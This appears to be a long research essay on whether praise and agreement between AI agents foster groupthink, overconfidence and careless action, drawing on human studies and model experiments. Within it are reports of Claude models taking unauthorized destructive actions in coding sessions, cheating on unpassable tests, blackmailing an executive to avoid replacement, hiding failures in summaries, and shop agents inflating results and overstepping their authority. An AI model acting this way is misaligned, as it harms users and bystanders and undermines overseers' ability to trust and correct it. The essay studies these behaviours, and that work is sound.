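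In *Recasting Janis's Groupthink Model* (1998), Glen Whyte argued that the main danger in groupthink is inflated collective efficacy, a group's belief in its own ability, which often grows out of past success. He proposed that such a group, when it must choose between accepting a certain loss and gambling to avoid it, will gamble. Whyte reinterpreted earlier research and well-known failures without running a new experiment, so his proposal remains a hypothesis. It suggests that a compliment about ability, such as "We are very good at this", is more likely to raise a group's belief in its ability than an expression of goodwill such as "I'm glad you're on the team".

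Whyte's account also fits the Village better than Janis's. Nothing threatened the agents during the week of kindness, and they were celebrating completed acts. Paul 't Hart, a political scientist, had already distinguished the groupthink of frightened groups from what he called collective overoptimism, in which a group sees a chance of great success and ignores the risks. He classed the Iran–Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, as collective overoptimism. He also argued that the people involved did not need to be close friends, because strong ties to Reagan were enough to make them do what they thought he wanted.

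### Support that brings out mistakes

Some forms of support make groups more careful. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, found that well-run hospital units reported more medication errors, though she had expected them to make fewer. Their nurses were probably less afraid to admit mistakes, which let the units catch and discuss them.

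Edmondson called this climate psychological safety, a shared belief that members can admit an error, ask for help or raise a problem without anyone holding it against them. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more of it sought more feedback, discussed mistakes more openly and performed better. She distinguished it from cohesion, which she thought could make people less willing to disagree. Like the research on executives, her studies are observational, and a team may come to feel safe because it performs well.

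Her work and the research on flattery are consistent if the effect of warmth depends on the behaviour it rewards. Suppose an agent on the food bank team points out that the coordinator never asked to hear from them. Praise such as "Good catch, we should check that first" makes the next objection easier to raise, while "Brilliant email, she'll love it" rewards the plan instead. A count of compliments would treat the two messages as equal, and a filter that removed every compliment would remove the useful one.

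### What may carry over to agents

On this evidence, admiration for a leader's or group's judgment is the most harmful kind of warmth, especially when agreement comes with it. The evidence that personal liking does harm is weaker and comes mostly from large groups. In Turner's experiments, closeness became harmful when the group also had an image to protect. Commitment to the task seems to help, as does welcoming bad news.

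Several of the human causes may have no counterpart in agents. Bertram Raven found that President Nixon's aides often disliked one another but wanted "with all their hearts and souls" to belong to the inner circle. None of them had held elected office, so their standing depended on Nixon. An agent that objects does not lose a career or a social circle. It has no long friendships to protect, beyond any recorded in its memory file, and no obvious reason to fear having its failures shown to a class of students. But models learned from human writing, in which people defer to bosses and spare colleagues' feelings. They might reproduce that behaviour without the fear behind it, and only experiments on models can show whether they do.

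The organizational causes of groupthink apply to AI agents much more easily. McCauley found that the best predictors of groupthink in Janis's cases were isolation from outside advice, a leader who promotes a plan, and similarity among members, though this ranking is based on only eight decisions. Agent teams can have all three features in an extreme form. Their members may be copies of one model, a lead agent may give them its plan along with their tasks, and the people they affect usually cannot join the conversation. Filtering compliments out of the agents' messages would not change these conditions.

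## How praise builds up between agents

Praise builds up between agents in some settings. Two copies of one model with no task often end up thanking each other and celebrating, and two agents running a real shop did the same overnight. How much the praise builds up depends on the model, its partner and whether the agents have a task. There is much less evidence that it changes the agents' decisions.

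### The feedback loop

Developers finish training most models by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreeable ones. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in several model families trained this way and traced it partly to those preferences. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after users complained that it endorsed obviously false claims.

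When two such models work together, one writes a warm message and the scaffold places it in the other's context. The second model is likely to continue the warm conversation with another warm message, perhaps a slightly warmer one. That reply enters the first model's context, and the process repeats. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to repeatedly asking an AI to recreate its own picture, so that tiny biases add up.

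A simple formula shows how the loop can lead to very different levels of warmth. Suppose a model answers a message of warmth *w* with a reply of warmth *a* + *gw*, where *a* is its ordinary friendliness and *g* is how strongly it reflects the warmth it receives. If *g* is below 1, two copies of the model settle at a warmth of *a*/(1 − *g*). With *a* = 1, that level is 2 if *g* is 0.5 and 10 if *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the warmth rises with every message until the models have no stronger words left to use.

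A human partner usually breaks the loop by not joining in. If the person's messages stay at a warmth of 1, the model with *g* = 0.9 stays at 1.9 instead of climbing to 10. A failed test, a complaint or a new request can also break the loop. Two agents that read only each other's messages get no such correction.

Experiments on scaffolds suggest that repetition makes sycophancy worse. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single answers with work that passed through feedback loops, checkpoints for reconsidering and rounds of refinement. The loops made the models more sycophantic, shifting them towards harmful agreement rather than justified correction. The paper's examples concern endorsement, such as confirming that faulty code is correct, so it is better evidence that agreement builds up than that compliments do.

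### Measuring excess praise

The loop of mutual praise starts with a compliment, and models readily give compliments, earned or not. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues measured excess praise as the praise a user's contribution received minus the praise it warranted.

They split each answer into sentences. A language model then marked the sentences that praised the user and rated the strength of each from 0 to 1. The sum of these ratings is the observed praise, *P*. The warranted praise, *W*, depends on the quality of the contribution, *V*, and the quality to expect from that user, *E*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

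*W* = *α* × *σ*(*β*₀ + *β*₁(*V* − *E*))

Here *σ* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so warranted praise grows as users beat expectations but eventually levels off. Two of the researchers judged whether the praise in 1,000 answers was excessive, and the team fitted the constants to part of those judgments. The excess is *P* − *W*, or zero if the user received less praise than the contribution warranted. By this measure, warm congratulations on a simple sum are fine for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. The full score is a weighted sum of the excess praise for the person, the process and the outcome.

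The measure agrees well with human judgment. Given one answer that the researchers had called excessive and one that they had not, it ranked the pair correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. When the judgments came instead from two experienced schoolteachers with no training in the method, the measure ranked pairs correctly 84% of the time.

Excess praise appeared in 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. It was concentrated in matters of judgment. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. When a user, supposedly a teacher, offered the empty sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude praised its "poetic, contemplative quality".

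Praise also rose far too little as users deserved more of it. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's conversations into tenths by how much praise the user deserved. From the lowest tenth to the highest, average deserved praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but average actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Users in the lowest tenth therefore got about ten times the praise they deserved, while those in the highest got less than a quarter of it.

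All of this concerns praise of users in short conversations, and agents may address colleagues differently. If the pattern carries over, a team's praise should be most inflated for work whose quality is a matter of judgment, like the email to the food bank, and least inflated for code that either runs or fails. Asking for an opinion may inflate praise further. Adding "What do you think?" to a user's message raised Qwen3 30B's rate of excess praise from 20.4% to 37.7%, and agents who review one another's work ask that question constantly. A researcher could apply the measure to a team by taking *E* from each agent's past record and *V* from independent reviewers.

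### Two copies of one model

Friendly exchanges between copies of a model can grow into effusive thanks. In 2025 Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them only open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In passages that Nautilus reprinted, Anthropic reported that 90 to 100% of the conversations quickly turned to consciousness or the copies' own existence, then moved consistently to "profuse mutual gratitude" and spiritual or poetic language. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning an endpoint that conversations repeatedly fall into. Kyle Fish, who set up the conversations at Anthropic, recalled "spirals of gratitude" in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*.

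Having a task reduced the drift but didn't always prevent it. Anthropic ran automated tests that gave the models particular tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of those interactions reached the same state within 50 turns, according to an Anthropic figure quoted in a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten.

Later Claude models behave differently. In April 2026, Anthropic published a larger comparison in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of the model. For each model in the comparison, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns, all starting from some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". It counted conversations as spiritual bliss if they ended in long runs of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji.

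| Model | Reported ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

By this definition, the bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. The number of emoji per conversation fell from 1,306 in Opus 4.1 to 0.2 in Opus 4.5, then rose to 37 in Mythos Preview. Some gratitude remained. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the copies thanked each other at length for letting the other have the last word, then continued talking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists no self-conversation test, so the April figures appear to be Anthropic's newest.

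Results from November 2026 suggest that the bliss state still occurs, and in other models as well as Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had each of seven models hold five 60-message conversations with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned each finished conversation to one of six phases, and the researchers counted the last two as spiritual bliss. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached those phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

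Anthropic found no bliss in the generation of models that includes Sonnet 4.5. Both results can be right, because the researchers used a different prompt and a broader definition of bliss. One Sonnet 4.5 conversation ended in "profound gratitude and peaceful silence", which fits the later definition but has none of the capitals, infinity symbols or emoji in Anthropic's.

However, neither definition counts praise. Lopez-Sola and colleagues treat the emergence of gratitude as the fourth phase, so two models could compliment each other for 60 messages without reaching bliss. A pair of GPT-4.1 nano copies ended in the fourth phase after admiring each other's myth about a "First Weaver". Other pairs compliment each other's work. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 repeatedly revised a "Growth Contract" for someone's career. One called the third version "excellent",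 and the other praised a "good ordering tweak". Each then asked the other for the personal details that the form needed, but neither had them, so the form was no use to either copy.

An experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues gives the best evidence that a task can break the loop. All five of DeepSeek V4 Flash's ordinary conversations, which opened with "Hello!", reached the bliss state. None of the three conversations that had the same instructions but opened with an arithmetic problem reached it. If the opening made no difference, there would be a 1 in 56 chance that the three conversations that didn't reach the state were exactly the three that opened with arithmetic. The sample is tiny and covers one model, but the result fits Anthropic's lower figure for conversations with a task.

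The same researchers tested whether these conversations made models less safe, and found that they mostly made them safer. With a finished conversation in its context, every model with room to improve gave safe responses to dangerous scientific questions more often, and only Grok became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Arithmetic conversations also made DeepSeek safer, so bliss may not be the cause. The tests did not cover whether a model would doubt a colleague's plan, which is very different from refusing to explain a poison.

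### Two different models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that mixing models changes the outcome but can also spread flattery, so it may not be an easy cure if copies of one model amplify each other. They paired different models for 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it, and compared these with debates in which a model argued against a copy of itself.

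To compare endpoints, they converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracted the average for its topic. Debates between copies of the same model ended in a region characteristic of that model. When two different models debated, the distance between their final messages was on average 23.6% smaller than the distance between their usual endpoints. The reduction was largest for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, at 68.0%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart than their usual endpoints.

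Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved from its own usual endpoint towards its partner's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (the whole distance). GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku averaged 0.266. Haiku also drew its partners towards its own habit of commenting on the conversation.

Flattery spread in the same way. A separate model scored each turn for praise of the partner or of the conversation. The researchers then took each model's score with a given partner and subtracted its score with copies of itself. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 raised their partners' flattery the most. The models were told to disagree in these debates, so friendly teammates might influence one another more.

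The formula for warmth gives a similar result when the model with *g* = 0.9 is paired with one whose *g* is 0.5. The effusive model settles at about 3.5, instead of the 10 it reaches with its own copy, while the restrained one settles at about 2.7 instead of 2. Pairing two effusive models from different companies may not reduce their warmth at all. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, escalating together into ever more ornate language about "cosmic comedy".

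### A shop with an AI chief executive

Most of these conversations had no purpose beyond talk or debate. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes in full the shop mentioned earlier, where the agents had a business to run. In the first phase, a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They also gave Claudius better tools, including customer records and a web browser, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive.

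Cash set targets, and Claudius had to report back to it in a private channel. In one message, Cash praised Claudius's "excellent execution" on a day when revenue was 208% of target. It also required its approval for all financial decisions and a margin of at least 50% on every price. In the same message, Cash wrote that the shop was still $12,287.25 short of its quarterly goal, but the shortfall calculated from the message's own figures was $12,350.80.

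The new executive, Cash, approved about eight of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently for every one it refused. It refused more than a hundred, so it must have approved over 800. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item rather than part of it.

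This could leave the shop worse off. Suppose it sold $10 items and gave 100 discounts of 20% and 10 full refunds a month, at a cost of $300. If discounts fell to 20 and refunds rose to 30, the cost would be $340. Anthropic did not publish the actual amounts, but it suggested that the shop may have become profitable despite the executive.

The approval rate alone does not show that Cash supervised badly. Approving eight in nine requests might have been right if Claudius had asked only in deserving cases, but its record in the first phase makes it unlikely that Claudius was so selective.

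The two agents sometimes kept talking at night, and staff found pages of congratulation in the morning. Cash announced "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and celebrated going from no revenue to $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes, plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", although the shop had machines only in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius called this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement" and repeated Cash's slogans with a tick beside each, as if they were verified results. Anthropic points out the resemblance to spiritual bliss. Here the agents praising each other were doing a job, and one supervised the other, but Anthropic does not report whether they approved worse deals afterwards.

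Cash was enthusiastic with customers too. A product engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose and the customer paying it if the price fell. The second agent approved, and neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan and apologized. Cash's praise went to the customer, though, so this is not a case of agents flattering each other into a mistake.

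Claudius could also defer to its executive, Cash. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that the offer would have needed Cash's approval anyway, which was a weak safeguard given Cash's record.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the agents' failures, and neither depends on praise. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, Cash might have approved the same refunds even if Claudius had requested them curtly. Anthropic could have tested this by rewriting the agents' messages in a neutral tone and comparing Cash's decisions.

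A model that supervises another does not necessarily praise it. Anthropic reports that staff who used Claude Mythos Preview for software work sometimes found it "disrespectful" to the subagents it directed. It gave them commands that read as shouting, explained trivial things at length and left out context they needed. It could also supervise carefully. When one subagent returned false information, Mythos Preview noticed, worked out why and fixed the underlying problem.

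In the shop, required procedures helped more than the executive did. In the first phase, Claudius had tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic now instructed it to check both with its research tools before replying. Its prices and promised waits increased but were more realistic. A third agent, Clothius, which designed and sold merchandise, also did better than the executive, which Anthropic attributes partly to Clothius's clearly separate role. More forceful instructions eventually stopped most of the overnight rambling.

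This ranking is Anthropic's judgment, not the result of a controlled comparison. The models, tools and instructions all changed during the second phase, and employees had grown tired of haggling. But the procedure had an advantage over Cash because it made Claudius look up prices and delivery times outside the conversation, while Cash could offer only the opinion of another copy of the same model.

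## What praise may do to a single model's caution

Cash's congratulations would matter most if they made Claudius check less before acting. Anthropic did not test whether they did, but it has studied what happens inside other Claude models shortly before they act carelessly. When its researchers artificially strengthened activity associated with peace and relaxation, one model was less likely to stop and think, and it took more destructive actions. Whether an ordinary compliment produces the same activity is much less clear.

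### Finding and strengthening a direction

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for passages about fear tend to lie to one side of the average point, the line from the average towards them is a "direction" for fear.

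Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. Then they fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations, skipping the opening of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear. The direction for an emotion *e* is roughly

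*v*ₑ = average activation in stories about *e* − average activation across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text, since those probably reflected something else.

Researchers can read a model by measuring how far its activations point along *v*ₑ. They can also add a multiple of *v*ₑ to the activations while the model runs. Vennemeyer and colleagues used this second method, called steering, to separate praise from agreement. Reading shows only that some activity accompanies a behaviour, so researchers use steering to test whether changing the activity changes the behaviour. A steering strength of 0.1 means that the added vector is one-tenth as large as a typical activation.

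The directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol and only the number giving the dose was changed, activity along the "afraid" direction rose and activity along the "calm" direction fell as the dose became dangerous.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a plain-language summary of the research, emphasizes that none of this implies that the model feels anything. The same direction becomes active whether the fear is a fictional character's, a user's or the assistant's. Its activity also mostly follows the emotion relevant to the current passage and does not persist like a mood. Any lasting effect of a compliment would therefore probably depend on the agent's context or memory file.

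### Preferences and flattery

Steering changed which activities Sonnet 4.5 preferred. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They then steered the model as it read some of the options, leaving the activities themselves unchanged. Steering toward "blissful" raised an option's score by 212 points on average, and steering toward "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an option that had been evenly matched with another would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

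If praise for an outreach plan had a similar effect, the plan would become more attractive without any new evidence that people wanted it. A later comparison gives some reason to doubt this. When Anthropic tested four Claude models on 3,600 more realistic tasks for the Mythos Preview system card, the models' preferences correlated with how intense the emotion was (0.35 to 0.43) but hardly with how pleasant it was (−0.14 to 0.22). "Alarmed" was among the emotions most strongly linked to Sonnet 4.6's favourite tasks.

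Steering Sonnet 4.5 toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made it more sycophantic in conversations where a user pushed back on its answers. Suppressing them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

One user told Sonnet 4.5 that their paintings predicted disasters and asked what it thought. Without steering, the model politely suggested counting the paintings that had not come true. Steered toward "loving" at +0.1, it referred to the user's "gift" and asked what they would love to paint next. Steered away from "loving" at −0.1, it rejected the idea more bluntly than it had without steering. Steered away from "calm" at −0.1, it swore at the user and ordered them to see a psychiatrist immediately. An agent with suppressed warmth might therefore object more often without judging any better, and its teammates might find the objections easier to dismiss.

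### Acting without stopping to think

The evidence closest to the claim about caution comes from the same Mythos Preview card. Anthropic studied destructive actions in coding sessions, meaning hard-to-undo steps the user had not authorized. Examples include deleting files the user never mentioned, overwriting another developer's work and posting private credentials publicly. Some of these actions harm people outside the conversation.

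The researchers took real sessions from inside the company, cut them off just before the destructive action, and let the model continue from there many times. The model was less likely to do damage if it first wrote out some reasoning. Steering changed how often it did so:

| Directions strengthened | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
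| Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

The effects were modest. *Section 4b*, an online summary of this part of the card, estimates from the charts that destructive actions rose by about 4% with the positive emotions and fell by 5 to 6% with the other two groups. If these are percentage points, steering towards peace instead of away from it added about one destructive action in every 25 continuations. The model had also already gone wrong once in these sessions.

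The same pattern appeared without steering. Sessions that ended in destruction had more positive emotional activity in the preceding steps, and less activity linked to negative emotions or rigour, than similar sessions in which the model stopped to think. This makes the steering result less likely to be just an artefact of tampering with the model. The cause in ordinary sessions is still not established, because work that is going smoothly could produce both more positive activity and fewer pauses.

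Anthropic suspects the model resembles people here, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act in a bad mood. On this view, the positive directions push the model to act now, while the negative ones push it to stop and consider the risks.

Anthropic ran these experiments on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, in which destructive actions were more of a problem. The table of contents in Anthropic's June 2026 card for the successor models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists no repeat of the steering test. According to that card, Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

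### Calm and cheating

Calm had the opposite effect when Sonnet 4.5 was stuck. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases. Increasing "calm" from −0.1 to +0.1 cut the cheating rate from about 65% to 10%, while the same increase in "desperate" raised it from about 5% to 70%.

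A second test cast the model as an email assistant that discovers it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Strengthening "calm", "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone does not explain the behaviour. Suppressing "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. That result resembles the one for Mythos Preview, where worry seemed to protect against rash action.

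The effect may depend on the agent's situation, which would reconcile these findings. A stuck agent may cheat, and calm helps it accept failure instead. An agent that is free to proceed needs a reason to stop, and calm may remove one. The food bank email is the second kind of case, since nothing prevents the team from sending it.

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, goes further and argues that the directions may track situations, such as having no way forward or having found one, and may look emotional only because people describe situations in emotional language. Her best example comes from the Mythos Preview card, in which the model was asked to prove something unprovable. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose while the model struggled and dropped when it settled on a trivial trick. Activity along "hopeful" and "satisfied"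 then rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

Peiris also argues that if desperation drove the cheating, steering towards it should have produced desperate-sounding text, but the text was calm. This is less convincing, because people can act out of desperation without sounding desperate. Her alternative, however, that the activity tracks the situation, makes a different prediction about praise. If the activity tracks warmth, "You're a wonderful colleague" might be enough to make an agent less careful. If she is right, "The plan is finished and everyone has signed off" should have a stronger effect, and the agents' announcements of completed acts in the Village may have mattered more than their praise for one another.

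### From steering to compliments

A model may not respond to a compliment with pleasant activity. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished Sonnet 4.5 with the same model before its training as an assistant, using one message that called the model the wisest AI the user had ever encountered and "basically perfect". The finished model had less activity along "jubilant" and "ecstatic" and more along "uneasy" and "troubled". It replied that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable".

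So training can dampen a model's response to flattery. But this test used a single message, and it compared two stages of training rather than praise and a neutral remark. The finished model might still have had more positive activity than it would have after "Please continue". Praise for a piece of work, from a cooperating agent that has apparently read it, may also affect a model more than being called perfect.

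Positive wording in general had little effect on Mythos Preview's emotion-related activity. Anthropic rewrote 90 questions about the model's circumstances to sound more positive. For example, it reworded a question about conversations ending to invite the model to find something meaningful in them. Just before the model answered, activity linked to sadness fell from 0.014 to 0.007 and activity linked to joy rose from −0.004 to 0. In the comparison with distressed users, the corresponding figures were 0.043 for sadness and −0.028 for joy. In the example Anthropic charted, activity linked to pleasant emotions was higher while the model read the positive question, no higher at the start of its answer, and slightly higher again in the following paragraph. The questions contained no praise, and Anthropic did not measure whether the wording changed the model's actions.

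Success may do more than compliments to produce positive states. Anthropic analyzed conversations on Claude.ai and found that Claude expressed positive emotion in 40.6% of them, and that 92.8% of those cases involved successfully helping someone. Users often say something nice after being helped, so the effects of success and compliments are hard to separate. To test them separately, researchers would need to praise some agents for failed work and leave some successes unpraised.

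Even if a compliment does produce pleasant activity in a model, that activity may be closer to excitement than to quiet states such as "peaceful" and "relaxed". Cash and Claudius, for example, congratulated each other in capital letters. Excitement might also reduce deliberation, but the results for relaxation don't establish that. A small, natural change may also have a different effect from a large, artificial one, not just a weaker one. When Anthropic strongly amplified Mythos Preview's internal feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model became less likely to search for passwords and other credentials, because it identified the danger and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct before stronger amplification suppressed it.

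Praise also need not make a model more agreeable. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the directions for praise and agreement using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen3-30B, the similarity between praise and agreement, whether true or false, stayed below 0.2 in every layer. True and false agreement had a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and separated only later. When the researchers removed the praise direction, they could still detect agreement just as well.

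This can be consistent with the finding that "loving" makes Sonnet 4.5 more sycophantic, because a broad direction can overlap with several narrower ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues give the same explanation for why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole. Their directions concern only the praise a model gives, but still suggest that training a team's agents to write fewer compliments might leave the agents just as ready to endorse a bad plan.

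### Feedback and confidence

A more direct approach is to put the praise in the model's context rather than change its activations. Anthropic came close to doing this with Mythos 5. Its researchers showed models a coding session with clear failures, such as failing tests, and asked for a summary of the work. Some requests were neutral, while others began "Looks like you did a great job!" An honest model should mention the failures in either case.

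Mythos 5 hid failures slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8 but much less often than earlier Claude models, some of which gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Anthropic's discussion does not separate the praised requests from the neutral ones. Comparing them would be an easy way to test whether a compliment makes a model less candid about its own mistakes. The compliment also implies that the work succeeded, so a difference could come from reluctance to contradict the user rather than overconfidence.

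Other experiments have used feedback that carries information. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compares how far advice moved a model's confidence with how far it would move an ideal reasoner's. Supporting advice moved the model's confidence 1.095 times as far as the ideal reasoner's, and opposing advice moved it 2.58 times as far. In this setting, criticism had far too much influence and encouragement only slightly too much, which is the reverse of what the claim about teams would suggest. But the advice was about whether an answer was right, so the encouragement was agreement and not praise.

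In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model still overestimated its chances of success after seeing its own repeated failures, although some, especially Claude models, became much less overconfident. Even a modest drop in overconfidence led to far fewer risky decisions, because the models were risk-averse and many of their choices were close.

If the reverse also holds, praise could do harm even if its effect on confidence were too small to detect in most experiments. An agent that estimates a 0.78 chance that the food bank coordinator would welcome its email should not send it, because the threshold is 0.8. If a compliment raised that estimate to 0.82, the agent would send the email.

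## How agreement silences doubt and raises confidence

A teammate's agreement could raise an agent's confidence in the food bank email much more than a compliment would. That increase is sometimes justified, because another agent's opinion can be evidence. But discussion often raises confidence without raising accuracy, and groups of people and of models regularly abandon a right answer that one member had at the start. Nearly all the experiments behind these findings studied agreement, and none varied praise.

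### False corroboration

Suppose three agents each think there is a 70% chance that the coordinator would welcome the email, and that without any evidence they would have called it even. For each agent, the odds of a welcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. If the agents reached their views from separate evidence, they can multiply the odds:

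(0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, which is a probability of 12.7/13.7, or about 93%.

If all three read the same page of the food bank's website, they share one piece of evidence, and the chance is still 70%. Sending the email then has an expected value of 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5. Agents who multiply the odds anyway calculate an expected value of 0.93 − 4 × 0.07 = +0.65 and send it.

A second round makes this worse. If each agent reports 93% and the others again treat the reports as separate evidence, the odds rise to about 2,050 to 1, or 99.95%, although nobody has learned anything. If two agents share a source while the third has its own, the correct probability is about 84%, just above the threshold of 0.8. The decision depends on how many separate sources the agents have, and they can't learn that number by counting the agents who agree.

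Agent teams are especially prone to this error because their members are often copies of one model reading the same messages. Kaddour and colleagues found that even models from different companies can share mistakes. The Village agents who repeated that Heifer had "validated" their tool all relied on one agent's misreading of an email.

### Talking makes people surer

People also become more confident after talking to others, whether or not they learn anything. In *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, Heath and Gonzalez (1995) had participants talk to others and then make a final decision alone. When participants predicted sports results, talking raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

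Agreement can't fully explain the rise in confidence, because participants who met unanimous disagreement often kept their choice without becoming less sure of it. Heath and Gonzalez suggested that explaining a choice makes people more confident in it. In their third study, people who worked alone to build a case for their position also became more confident.

Confidence can also mislead a group about which member to follow. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that people's confidence reflects how widely others share their answer, not whether it is right. Following the more confident of two people therefore works well on questions that most people get right, and badly on questions that most people get wrong. Koriat (2015) found that letting pairs talk made them do even better on the first kind of question and even worse on the second.

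A pair that shares a bias can't correct it by talking. Minson et al. (2011) asked long-term dance partners to estimate their own performance scores. Both partners tended to guess too high, and working together did not make their estimates more accurate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes related research in which pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to outside input. This is a small piece of evidence that working together makes people discount outsiders' opinions, but it does not concern outsiders' interests, such as the coordinator's time.

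### Rising confidence without agreement

Models can become surer of themselves even when another model argues against them. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 three-round debates on six policy motions. After each speech, the model privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should average 50%. Their estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, before the models had seen any opposing argument, and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by putting their own chance at 75% or more.

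The same thing happened when models debated copies of themselves. Even when the instructions stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the models' average estimate rose from 50% to 57.1% over the debate.

Nobody was agreeing with these debaters or praising them. They stated each number just after writing their own speech and before seeing the opponent's reply, so building a case may have raised their confidence, as it did for Heath and Gonzalez's participants. An agent that has just written six paragraphs in favour of an email might become surer of it in the same way, even without teammates.

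In the advice experiment described earlier, opposing advice lowered models' confidence too much. The debaters may have responded differently because they had a side to defend. They were also all models from early 2025 or before, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may judge their chances better.

### Debates that lose the right answer

When models work together on a question, they can lose a right answer that one of them had at the start. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, had two or three models answer multiple-choice questions, read one another's answers and revise their own over five rounds. They looked at cases where the models disagreed at first and at least one was right. On common-sense questions, two copies of Qwen3-32B failed to agree on the right answer in 82% of those cases, and two copies of Llama 3.3 70B failed in 86%. Some of these failures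 were continued disagreements rather than shared mistakes. With three copies, the failure rates fell to 43% and 49%.

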